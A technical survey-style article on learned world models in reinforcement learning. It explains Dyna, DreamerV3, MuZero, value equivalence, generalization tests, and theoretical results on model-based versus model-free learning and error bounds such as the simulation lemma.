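# Generalization of Learned World Models and Model-Based Agents

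## World models, and what it means for them to generalize

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in an environment so as to collect more of a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a function that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. An agent is model-based if it uses its world model to plan or to generate simulated experience to train on. A model-free agent learns how to act directly from experience, without predicting the next state. Researchers have long hoped that model-based agents would better handle situations they had not trained on, since knowledge of how an environment works should stay useful when the layout or the task changes.

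Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and even systems that output actions. In reinforcement learning, the term usually has a narrower meaning, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give in *World Models* as a learned transition function paired with a reward predictor. This narrower meaning makes it possible to compare agents that have a world model with agents that lack one.

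### The problem the agent has to solve

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

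Take a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. The robot can step left or right. It earns 1 when it reaches the charger, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other step. Let γ be 0.9. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, for instance "always step right". A value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from each state under a policy:

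V(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

Under "always right", cell 4 is worth 1, cell 3 is worth 0.9, cell 2 is worth 0.81 and cell 1 is worth about 0.73. Under "always left", all four cells are worth 0.

A model-free agent could finish training with only those four numbers, or only the policy. A world model of the corridor instead contains the rules that "right" raises the cell number by one, "left" lowers it by one, and arriving in cell 5 gives a reward of 1. If the charger moves to cell 1, the old values are misleading in every cell and the old policy moves the agent away from the charger. The two rules about movement still hold, and an agent that has them needs only the new reward to work out what to do. This is most of the intuitive case for world models, but it assumes that the agent learned the rules and not some regularity that happened to match them in the training data.

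Most agents of interest see camera images or game screens instead of cell numbers. They have to build a latent state, a compressed internal description, from their observations so far, and many world models make predictions about that state.

### Three uses of a learned model

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a model might help. Many agents combine them.

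The first is to generate training experience. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a class of agents that learn from both the real environment and a learned model of it. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model and its value estimates. Then it picks some states and actions, uses the model to predict the outcomes, and updates its value estimates on those too. The learning rule treats these simulated transitions "as if they had actually occurred" (*Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, 2012). Suppose the robot has visited all the other cells and then reaches the charger for the first time. It learns from that real step that cell 4 is valuable. Simulated steps from cells 3, 2 and 1 then carry that value back down the corridor without the robot having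 to move.

An agent can also use a model to plan as it acts. In model predictive control (MPC), the agent searches over action sequences in the model, carries out the first action or the first few, observes what happened, and plans again. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, which samples random action sequences, rolls each one through the model, keeps those whose predicted end state is nearest the goal, samples new sequences around them, and repeats. Frequent replanning limits compounding error, the growth of prediction error as each step of a rollout builds on the last. Tree search instead builds a tree of possible futures one step at a time and devotes most of its computation to the promising branches. Both methods search for high-scoring plans, so both can choose ones that score well in the model but badly in the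 environment, a problem known as model exploitation.

The third use of a world model is to shape the agent's internal representations, which requires no rollouts. A network trained to predict what comes next must keep the information that prediction requires in its internal layers, and the policy and value function can use the same layers. Learning a model may therefore improve an agent's performance even if the agent never plans with it. When adding a model improves results in an experiment, the improvement may not be due to planning.

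### One cycle of Dreamer

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that learn behaviour inside a model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, DreamerV3, which has three neural networks: the world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

The cycle begins in the real environment, where the actor chooses actions directly, without search. The agent stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.

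Next, the world model trains on sequences from that memory. At each time step, an encoder compresses the image into a discrete code, while a recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier codes and actions. A dynamics predictor uses only the summary to predict the code before the image arrives. Other parts of the model use both the summary and the code to predict the reward (the reward head), predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the image. Training minimizes three losses. The prediction loss covers image, reward and continuation. The dynamics loss moves the predicted code towards the actual code. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the actual code towards the predicted one, so that codes become easier to predict. The model could minimize the last two losses alone by producing codes that contain no information and are therefore perfectly predictable.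 Hafner and colleagues prevent this by switching both off once they fall below a small threshold, leaving only the prediction loss, which keeps information in the code.

The actor and critic then train on imagined rollouts, which start from states in the replayed experience, last 16 steps and require no images. At each step, the actor chooses an action, the dynamics predictor produces the next latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward. The critic learns to predict the return along these rollouts, using its own estimate for the return beyond the last step. The actor raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. The critic also gets some training on the stored real trajectories, but the actor learns only from imagined ones. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting and adding to the buffer, and the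 world model, actor and critic train concurrently.

At test time, DreamerV3 chooses actions with its policy, which takes the world model's latent state as input. It does not use the model to simulate future steps, so any benefit from simulation in a new situation must come from what the policy learned during training.

### One cycle of MuZero

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), plans before every move using three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns the next latent state and a reward. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value.

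To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and walks down the tree, taking at every node the action with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average return the search has found so far through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions at the node. The factor c stays near 1.25 for searches of this size. P is the policy prior, the probability the prediction function gave the action before any search. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics and prediction functions evaluate one new node, and the search updates the averages along the path.

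When the search budget is small, the prior largely determines which of the model's predictions the search uses. After 50 visits to a node, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 would score above 4, so the search will have tried it long before then. An untried action with a prior of 0.01 would score only about 0.09, so the search will skip it as long as any alternative looks decent.

MuZero then samples its move in proportion to the visit counts (sharpened as training goes on) and stores the game in a replay buffer. For training, it draws a stored position and unrolls the dynamics function for five steps along the actions that the agent really took. At every step k it compares three predictions with three targets:

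loss = Σₖ ( reward lossₖ + value lossₖ + policy lossₖ ) + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward the agent observed. The value target in board games is the final result; in Atari it is the discounted sum of the next several real rewards plus the search's value estimate where that sum ends. The policy target is the distribution of visits that the search produced at that position, so the policy learns to imitate the outcome of the search and becomes a better prior for the next one. No term in the loss compares the latent state with anything in the environment.

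### What the model has to predict

Dreamer trains its world model to reconstruct observations, while MuZero does not, and this difference affects what each could do with a new task. Reconstruction encourages a model to represent everything visible, including objects that earned no reward in training but might matter later. However, it also uses some of the model's capacity on details such as moving clouds and background texture.

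Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the theory for the leaner choice. Their definition rests on the Bellman operator, which performs one step of lookahead. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, it returns

T_π v(s) = E( r(s,A) + γ v(S′) )

where A is an action drawn from the policy and S′ is the state that follows. Applied over and over, the operator converges on the policy's true value function. Two models are value-equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. For planning that stays within the sets, the models are interchangeable, however much they disagree about everything else.

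Suppose the set of policies for the corridor contains only "always right". A model in which "left" teleports the robot to a random cell is then value-equivalent to the true model, since the policy never steps left. Adding "always left" to the set rules that model out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. With the reward known and finitely many states and actions, identifying the true model takes as many independent policies as there are actions and as many independent functions as there are states, so the corridor needs two policies and five functions.

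They argue for such models on the grounds that a network of limited size should use its capacity for what planning needs. The same theorem also implies a limit on generalization, because equivalence holds only for the policies and functions in the sets, and a new reward brings new ones. A later version, proper value equivalence, drops the functions and requires only that the model yield the right long-run value for each policy in the set. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) recounts that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error in this sense. This connects the theory to MuZero, but still only for a given set of policies.

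Joint-embedding models learn to predict latent vectors, without reconstructing observations or needing rewards. An encoder maps each observation to a latent vector, and a predictor uses that vector and an action to predict the next vector. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the next observation. Used alone, this loss can be minimized by mapping every observation to the same point, a failure called representation collapse. In LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term that pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution. To plan, they encode an image of the goal and search for actions whose predicted end state is close to it, so the same model can take on a new goal without a reward head. One drawback of such models is that nobody can inspect their forecasts by eye, because they produce no readable pixel output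 (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026).

The type of model and the training loop are separate choices. *MuDreamer* (2024), for example, builds on Dreamer and drops the reconstruction.

### Four tests of generalization

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that "improving generalization" is underspecified until one says what varies, since a gain in one setting may come with a loss in another. They describe this variation with a contextual Markov decision process. A context, such as the random seed of a game level or a vector of physical parameters, stays fixed within an episode and can alter the reward, the dynamics, the starting state or how states look. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, and the test is zero-shot if there is no further training. Many papers report the generalization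 gap, which is the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts. An agent that acts at random has a gap near zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at test performance.

Four kinds of test recur in research on world models:

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layouts | The rules of movement and reward | Arrangement and appearance | Eight cells and different wallpaper |
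| New rewards | The dynamics | What earns reward | Stopping in cell 3 now pays |
| Changed dynamics | The reward | What actions do | On a wet floor a step can carry the robot two cells |
| New combinations | The dynamics, and the range of states and actions | Which actions occur in which states | A robot that only ever stepped right in cell 2 must step left there |

Anand and colleagues call the first two procedural and task generalization. They test new layouts with Procgen, a suite of 16 games that generates levels from random seeds. Test levels come from the same distribution as training levels, so the difficulty depends mainly on how many levels the agent has trained on. For new rewards they use Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The two categories overlap more than the table shows. A charger that moves to cell 1 could go in either row, and Anand and colleagues list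 new goal locations under procedural generalization but also give a goal location as an example of what a reward function might specify.

When the reward changes, even a correct model of the dynamics contains no information about what now earns reward. The agent has to get this information from a reward function that the experimenter supplies, a goal image, or a few rewarded examples. Experiments differ in which of these they provide. Methods also differ in how they handle new rewards; successor features, for example, store expected future features of states, from which an agent can compute values for new rewards.

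When the dynamics change, the learned model no longer matches the environment. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) sets up the typical case, in which gravity or friction varies between contexts, the reward function stays the same, and the agent never observes the context directly. Zhu explains that such an agent needs memory even when it observes the full physical state, because it must infer the current dynamics from past transitions.

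*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) precisely defines the test of new combinations. The values of each state variable and the actions must all lie within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations are rare or missing there. The paper's example is based on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position. Skilled demonstrations nearly always move towards the block when they are far from it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent must keep clear of the block, which requires only ordinary two-dimensional movement.

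If the action in the training data almost always follows from the state, a predictor can fit the data without using the action at all. For a robot that only ever stepped right, the rule "the cell number goes up by one" fits every recorded step but can't be used to plan a step left. Accuracy on the training data doesn't distinguish this shortcut from a model that learned the dynamics. The problem also affects tests on new rewards, because an agent pursuing a new goal will often need actions that the old goal gave it no reason to try.

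### Experience replay, the fair rival

A learned model can help an agent learn more from each real step. Experience replay is a simpler way to do this, which stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) and trains on it again later. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, compared replay with learned action models as two ways to speed up the same model-free methods.

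van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, explain why replay sets the standard that a model has to beat. For a state and action that the agent has already experienced, the stored transition is exactly what a perfect deterministic model would return. An agent that uses its model only to take single steps from remembered states, with the actions it took there before, can at best match replay. With an imperfect model it should do worse, and it will usually spend more computation as well. Comparisons therefore need a model-free agent that also has a replay buffer and makes a similar number of updates per real step. Otherwise the experiment may credit the model with an improvement that rereading old data would have delivered.

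Replay provides no outcome for an action the agent never tried in a given state. It also can't be used to look ahead from the current state, because in a rich environment that exact state is rarely in memory, and even when it is, the memory contains only what actually happened next. A learned model can predict an outcome in both cases, but the agent has no recorded outcome to check the prediction against.

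## Theory: when learning a model should generalize better than learning values or policies

A learned model can generalize beyond the replay buffer, but so can a value function, since a neural network trained to estimate values also gives estimates for states and actions outside its training data. Lin asked in 1992 why a model should generalize better than a value function. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer, which depends on the environment having structure that a model can exploit. Without such structure, there is no reason to expect the model to generalize better.

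### Two settings in which a model adds nothing

A tabular method keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair, so learning about cell 2 of a corridor doesn't change its entries for cell 3. A tabular model therefore contains only the transitions the agent has experienced, as does a replay buffer.

The second setting is linear. Let a vector of features φ describe each state, and let the agent estimate the value of a fixed policy as θ·φ, where θ is a vector of weights. From recorded transitions with features φᵢ, reward rᵢ and next features φᵢ′, the agent can fit a linear model by least squares: a matrix F that predicts the next features and a vector b that predicts the reward. The value weights inside that model satisfy

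θ = b + γFᵀθ

Multiplying both sides by Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ, the matrix that least squares inverts to obtain F and b, gives

Σᵢ φᵢ ( rᵢ + γ φᵢ′·θ − φᵢ·θ ) = 0

F and b have dropped out, and what remains defines the least-squares temporal-difference solution, which an agent can compute directly from the data without a model. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* proves that Dyna with a linear model converges to this same solution when it evaluates a fixed policy, so the simulated experience leads to the same answer as the real data alone.

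### What the data can rule out

The theorem of Young and colleagues concerns an agent that knows the reward function and knows that the true dynamics belong to a class of deterministic candidates. Each candidate has an optimal action-value function Q(s,a), the highest total reward achievable after taking action a in state s. The agent receives a dataset D of transitions and can use it in one of two ways.

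A value learner keeps every candidate Q that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation on each recorded transition from s to s′:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Call the surviving set H_B(D). Running Q-learning, a standard model-free method, to convergence on a fixed dataset is closely analogous. A model learner first discards all candidate dynamics that contradict the data, then keeps the optimal Q of each remaining candidate. Call this set H_M(D). The theorem states that

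H_M(D) ⊆ H_B(D)

H_M(D) is strictly smaller for some classes and datasets, but the two sets are equal for a tabular class, which includes every possible mapping from states and actions to next states.

The inclusion holds because a surviving model agrees with the recorded transitions, so its optimal Q, which satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere in the model, also satisfies it on those transitions. In the tabular case, the reverse inclusion also holds. Any Q that the value learner kept is optimal under some candidate dynamics, which may disagree with the data. If we overwrite that candidate's entries with the recorded transitions, the Bellman equation still holds. The patched dynamics belong to the class because every mapping does, so the model learner keeps this Q as well.

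A structured model class may exclude the patched dynamics. Young and colleagues give an example in which the state consists of a countdown and two bits. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if both bits are 1 when the countdown is at 0. It knows that each bit's next value depends only on that bit and the action, but it doesn't know what the actions do. The data contain six transitions, all from countdown 2, with each of three actions tried once when both bits are 0 and once when both are 1. From these, the agent can infer that one action flips the first bit, another flips the second, and the third changes nothing. Since the countdown can't affect the bits, the same rules must hold at countdown 1, so only one model and one value function remain possible.

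None of the six transitions earned a reward. A function that assigns 0 to everything except the final rewarding state satisfies the Bellman equation on all of them. It is also the correct value function for another member of the class, in which both bits always reset to 0, so the value learner cannot reject it. The bits did flip in the data, but the Bellman equation depends on the next state only through its value, and the wrong function gives all the recorded next states the same value.

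The theorem assumes that both learners have the same prior knowledge and that the true dynamics lie within the class. Neither assumption clearly holds for neural networks, whose prior knowledge is implicit in their architecture. An agent that started with the right value function would gain nothing from learning a model, and might do worse. Young and colleagues also cite Ng and Jordan's (2001) comparison of two classifiers. Naive Bayes, which models how the data arise, tended to do better when data were scarce. Logistic regression, which predicts the label directly, tended to do better once there was enough data, at least when the true model lay outside the assumed class. World models may well follow the same pattern, but the theorem can't show whether they do, because it assumes that the true dynamics lie within the class.

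### A maze of nine cells

Young and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary neural networks in a 3x3 grid. The goal is in the top left corner, and the agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Each training set contains all transitions from the eight mazes with a single wall, and the sets differ in how much data they include from the two-wall mazes used for testing.

Three agents learn action values with the same algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN). One trains on the recorded transitions. The other two train on rollouts from a learned model that start at recorded states and last one step for one agent and ten for the other. All three make the same number of updates on the same number of transitions. An agent fails if, in at least one cell of the test maze, most of its 30 training runs assign the highest value to a wrong action.

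| Two-wall data in the training set | Recorded data only | One-step model | Ten-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only the moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only transitions from the cell farthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With only the path data, the model-free agent has no data on what happens if it leaves the path. In one maze, the correct move from the bottom middle cell is right. In all the one-wall mazes, up is better than right in that cell, so the value network wrongly prefers up in this maze too. The model's generalization is easier because it depends only on the agent's position and whether there is a wall in the cell ahead, which can be learned from the one-wall mazes. A single imagined step up then gives the value network evidence that the move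 fails.

When the data comes only from the farthest cell, one-step rollouts reproduce transitions already in the dataset, while ten-step rollouts can reach the goal.

The bottom row is the only zero-shot test of the four, and the model did not help there. All rollouts start from recorded states, so the agent never trained in a two-wall maze, even in simulation. Young and colleagues expect that planning at test time would help, because the agent could then search from the unseen state. An agent like Dreamer, which does not plan at test time, would need training rollouts that reach such layouts.

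### Online tests in factored environments

The advantage should be largest in factored environments, where the state consists of several variables and each one's next value depends on only a few of the others. A model that learns these sparse mechanisms can predict familiar factors in combinations it has never met. Young and colleagues built three such environments in which agents collect their own data:

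- ProcMaze generates a new maze in every episode.
- ButtonGrid is a 5x5 grid in which stepping on a button toggles it, and the agent earns a reward when all the buttons are on.
- PanFlute has n pipes of different lengths. Each action activates the bottom of one pipe, and the activation climbs one cell per step. The agent earns a reward when all the pipe ends are active at once, which requires the n actions in one exact order. Random play produces that order with probability 1/nⁿ.

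Each environment occasionally jumps to a rewarding state by itself, so even a poor agent can learn what earns reward. All agents again used DQN. In each update, the replay agent trained on 320 stored transitions and the model-based agents on 32 rollouts of ten steps.

In ProcMaze and ButtonGrid, with a million real steps, a simple feedforward model and a Dreamer-like model with discrete latent states both clearly beat replay once the environments were complex enough. With 100,000 real steps and the same total number of updates, the simple model's lead grew, but the discrete latent model did much worse. The simple model can't represent correlations between state variables, but predicting these environments hardly requires them, so the restriction probably helped it learn from less data. A third model, with Gaussian latent states, mostly did poorly in both.

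On some of the harder versions of PanFlute, agents trained in a learned model outperformed an agent trained in a perfect copy of the environment. Young and colleagues suspected that the models' errors were helping the agents learn. With nine pipes, the true reward is 0 until all nine ends are active, but models trained for 10,000 steps predicted a reward that rose gradually with the number of active ends, so an agent could improve by activating one more end at a time. To test this further, they froze the simple model at various stages of its training and trained new value functions in each copy. Agents learned fastest in models with an intermediate amount of training, whose reward predictions were still smooth. High returns therefore don't prove that a model is accurate, and a comparison that measures only returns can wrongly attribute gains from a model's errors to its knowledge.

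Two further experiments show limits to the advantage. In OpenGrid, an empty grid with a separate input for each position, there is no structure to learn, and the simple model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. Knowing the dynamics helps an agent little until it has found out what earns reward, and removing the spontaneous rewards mostly hurt the model-based agent. Without those rewards, replay outperformed the model-based agent in PanFlute with a million steps.

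Young and colleagues also doubt that value-equivalent models such as MuZero's get the full benefit, since rewards, values and policies constrain a model less than observations do. They point to experiments in which Anand and colleagues improved MuZero with extra training signals.

### An exponential gap, and a way around it

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proved that the advantage of model-based over model-free learning can be exponential. It defines a model-free algorithm as one that has access to a state only through the values that a given set of candidate functions assign to it. Such an algorithm cannot distinguish two states that have the same values under every candidate.

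Their proof uses a family of environments that resemble combination locks. The agent makes d binary choices, and the state records them. At the final step, the environment replaces every choice that differs from a hidden code with the symbol 2. The agent earns a reward of 1 if no 2 appears and 0 otherwise. An agent that reads the symbols can work out the whole code from one episode, because each 2 marks a wrong choice. But every candidate value function assigns 0 to every final state that contains a 2, so a model-free algorithm learns only that it failed. It has to try codes one by one, and there are about a million of them when d = 20. For the general model-based algorithm that Sun and colleagues designed, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

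The model-based algorithm needs a model class that contains the true dynamics, which can be a much stronger requirement than a class that contains the true value function. The result also depends on which value functions the model-free algorithm has. If its class also includes value functions for other rewards, each of which checks a single symbol, their values reveal the state and the problem becomes easy, so predicting enough different rewards can replace learning a model in this example.

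Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the definition requires a set containing exactly the optimal value functions of the family, but deep reinforcement learning uses far less restricted networks. They also attribute much of the failure to the sparse reward. The objection seems right about DQN, whose network receives the raw state. Still, the lock shows more clearly than the two bits how learning from values can discard information about dynamics. Sun and colleagues showed, and *World Action Planner* (2026) restates, that tabular environments have no such gap.

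### Are dynamics simpler than policies?

Another argument for learning models is that they may be easier for a network to represent than policies or values. Writing down perfect play in chess, for example, would take more than the one page needed for the rules. If dynamics are generally simpler than the policies and values that follow from them, a network of limited size should learn the dynamics, and the agent should derive the rest by planning.

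Dong and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the dynamics are simple but the best policy is complex. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action deletes the first digit and shifts the others left. The other does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, which flips the digit in position H (ignoring carries). H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The reward is roughly the first digit. The best policy is to flip whenever the digit about to arrive in position H is a 0, so that more 1s reach the front later. This policy switches back and forth between the two actions as the state increases from 0 to 1, and it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. For H = 10 that is 2,048 pieces, while the dynamics need at most three linear pieces per action. They prove that any piecewise-linear policy that achieves 92% of the best possible return needs a number of pieces exponential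 in H. Looking k steps ahead with the model divides the number of pieces that the value function needs by 2ᵏ.

Such cases also arise by chance. Among 1,000 environments with random dynamics of at most four pieces, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When Dong and colleagues generated dynamics that fluctuated more, 68.7% of the environments had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. They trained agents in one environment whose optimal policy has 765 pieces. DQN fell short of the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. SLBO and MBPO, which train policies on model rollouts, also fell short, because a network still has to represent the finished behaviour. Planning with learned dynamics reached the optimum, and three steps of lookahead came close.

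Two later papers describe the same asymmetry in terms of circuits. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhu, Huang and Russell identify a broad class of environments in which small, shallow circuits can compute the dynamics and rewards, but shallow circuits for the optimal value function must be exponentially large. They also fitted networks to all three in robot simulations in the MuJoCo physics simulator and found consistently larger errors for the value function. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments in which very simple circuits can compute the reward, but computing the optimal policy and computing the optimal value are both NP-complete.

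The evidence from practical tasks is weaker. In MuJoCo, four steps of lookahead considerably improved a simulated humanoid's performance but did little in simpler environments. Dong and colleagues also report finding no realistic environment where a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal value function. In the robot tasks they tried, the model-free algorithm SAC matched the best known performance after enough training, and lookahead only reduced the data needed to reach it.

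The opposite case is easy to construct, and Dong and colleagues do so in a footnote. Part of the state is arbitrarily hard to predict, and the reward depends only on the rest. Suppose the corridor with the charger at its right end has a window onto a busy street. A model that reconstructs the camera image has to predict the traffic, while the best policy is still "always step right". A value-equivalent model could ignore the traffic, but to be useful for other goals, it would still have to learn what a left step does.

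Neither side of this argument can be right about all environments. Much depends on how many tasks the agent will face. Each new charger position may require another policy, but the same model of movement works for all of them. *World Action Planner* proves a result of this kind for tabular and linear settings in which tasks share their dynamics and differ in their rewards. Model-based exploration can pool data from every task, whereas an agent that imitates experts can learn each task only from that task's expert. With one task, imitation generally needs less data. The proof compares model-based exploration only with imitation, so it doesn't show that learning a model is better than learning values.

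### General agents encode a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue enough different goals, the dynamics of its environment can be recovered from its policy. The contrast between agents that learn a model and agents that learn values or policies therefore no longer holds for such agents.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with the state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach cell 2, then step right, then be in cell 4", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its dynamics never change. The agent observes the state fully and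 does not randomize its actions.

The proof extracts the dynamics by offering the agent choices. Suppose the floor is wet in cell 2, so that a right step sometimes carries the robot two cells, with unknown probability p. The robot can satisfy its goal in either of two ways. It can begin with a left step and then slide at most k times in 100 right steps from cell 2, or it can begin with a right step and then slide more than k times. The robot has no control over the sliding. Its only real decision is the first step, which commits it to one of the two outcomes, and a competent robot picks the likelier one. As k rises from 0, its first step switches from right to left when k is near 100p, and an observer can read off p. Repeating this for other transitions gives an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with error

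|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. For any δ below 1, this error bound shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Therefore, even an agent that often fails must encode accurate dynamics if it stays within δ on very long goals.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

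*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may randomize, provided δ is below one half, and it may have only partial observations of the state. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not randomize, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks as (log n)/n.

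The result for the partially observed case is fairly weak, as Cifuentes points out. After its first step, the agent can satisfy these goals by moving at random, since nothing penalizes delay. It may never find out that it has succeeded, because the goals refer to hidden states. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because in an environment where all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without encoding anything about the dynamics.

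For an agent with a single reward, nearly all of the contrast between policy and model remains. "Always step right" is the same policy for many values of p, so nobody could recover p from it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimally pursues goals only one step ahead need not encode any information about the transition probabilities. The theorems apply to agents that already succeed at a wide range of long goals, however they were trained. They establish that such an agent's policy contains information about the transition probabilities, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

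Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and they take this as a reason to build explicitly model-based ones. The conclusion follows if "model-free" means that the policy encodes no dynamics. But the term usually means that the agent never trains to predict the next state, and the theorem does not rule out such an agent becoming general, as long as its training puts information about the dynamics into its policy. The proof also does not show whether explicit prediction is a more efficient way to acquire that information, because it starts with an agent that already has it.

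The guarantee also covers new goals in one fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and find that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two state variables, X and Y, change within the same time step and one causes the other. An agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, but it can almost never tell from them which variable is the cause. A change to the environment that acts directly on X will affect Y if X is the cause but not if Y is.

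## Theory: how model errors accumulate and why optimization finds them

The theorems in favour of learning a model assume that the true dynamics are among the candidate models, but a neural network trained on limited data will get some transitions wrong. These mistakes cause compounding error and model exploitation.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, limits how far a policy's value in a model can lie from its true value. Suppose the agent knows the reward function and rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Suppose also that for every state and action, the model's prediction differs from the truth by at most ε in total variation, meaning that it puts at most a fraction ε of the probability on the wrong next states. Let V be the true value function of a policy and V̂ its value function in the model, and let P and P̂ be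 the corresponding probabilities of the next state under that policy. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other removes the immediate reward and leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ ( P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s) ) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) ( V(s′) − V̂(s′) )

where both sums run over next states s′. The first sum is the effect of a single wrong prediction. All values lie between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), so moving a fraction ε of the probability changes the expected value by at most εRmax/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error inherited from later steps. If D is the largest value error in any state, then D ≤ γεRmax/(1 − γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

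|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεRmax / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other reflects how much future reward each error can affect. If rewards can be as low as −Rmax, the range of values doubles and so does the bound. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the bound in this doubled form.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 99 Rmax. The largest possible value is 100 Rmax, so a model that is 99% right at every step comes with almost no guarantee. With γ = 0.9, the same model has a bound of 0.9 Rmax and the largest possible value is 10 Rmax, so the error is at most 9% of the maximum.

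Part of the 99 comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and after 200 steps twice as much as exists. They instead track the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. This overlap loses at most a fraction ε of itself per step, so at least 37% remains after 100 steps. With known rewards, their bound is

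|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεRmax / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε) )

which comes to 49.7 Rmax for γ = 0.99 and 0.83 Rmax for γ = 0.9.

Lobel and Parr also prove that tightening this bound further requires extra assumptions, because some environments reach it. Suppose a robot sits on a charger and earns 1 at every step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a pit, where it stays and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the value in the model is 50.3. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how researchers train the model rather than from sharper analysis.

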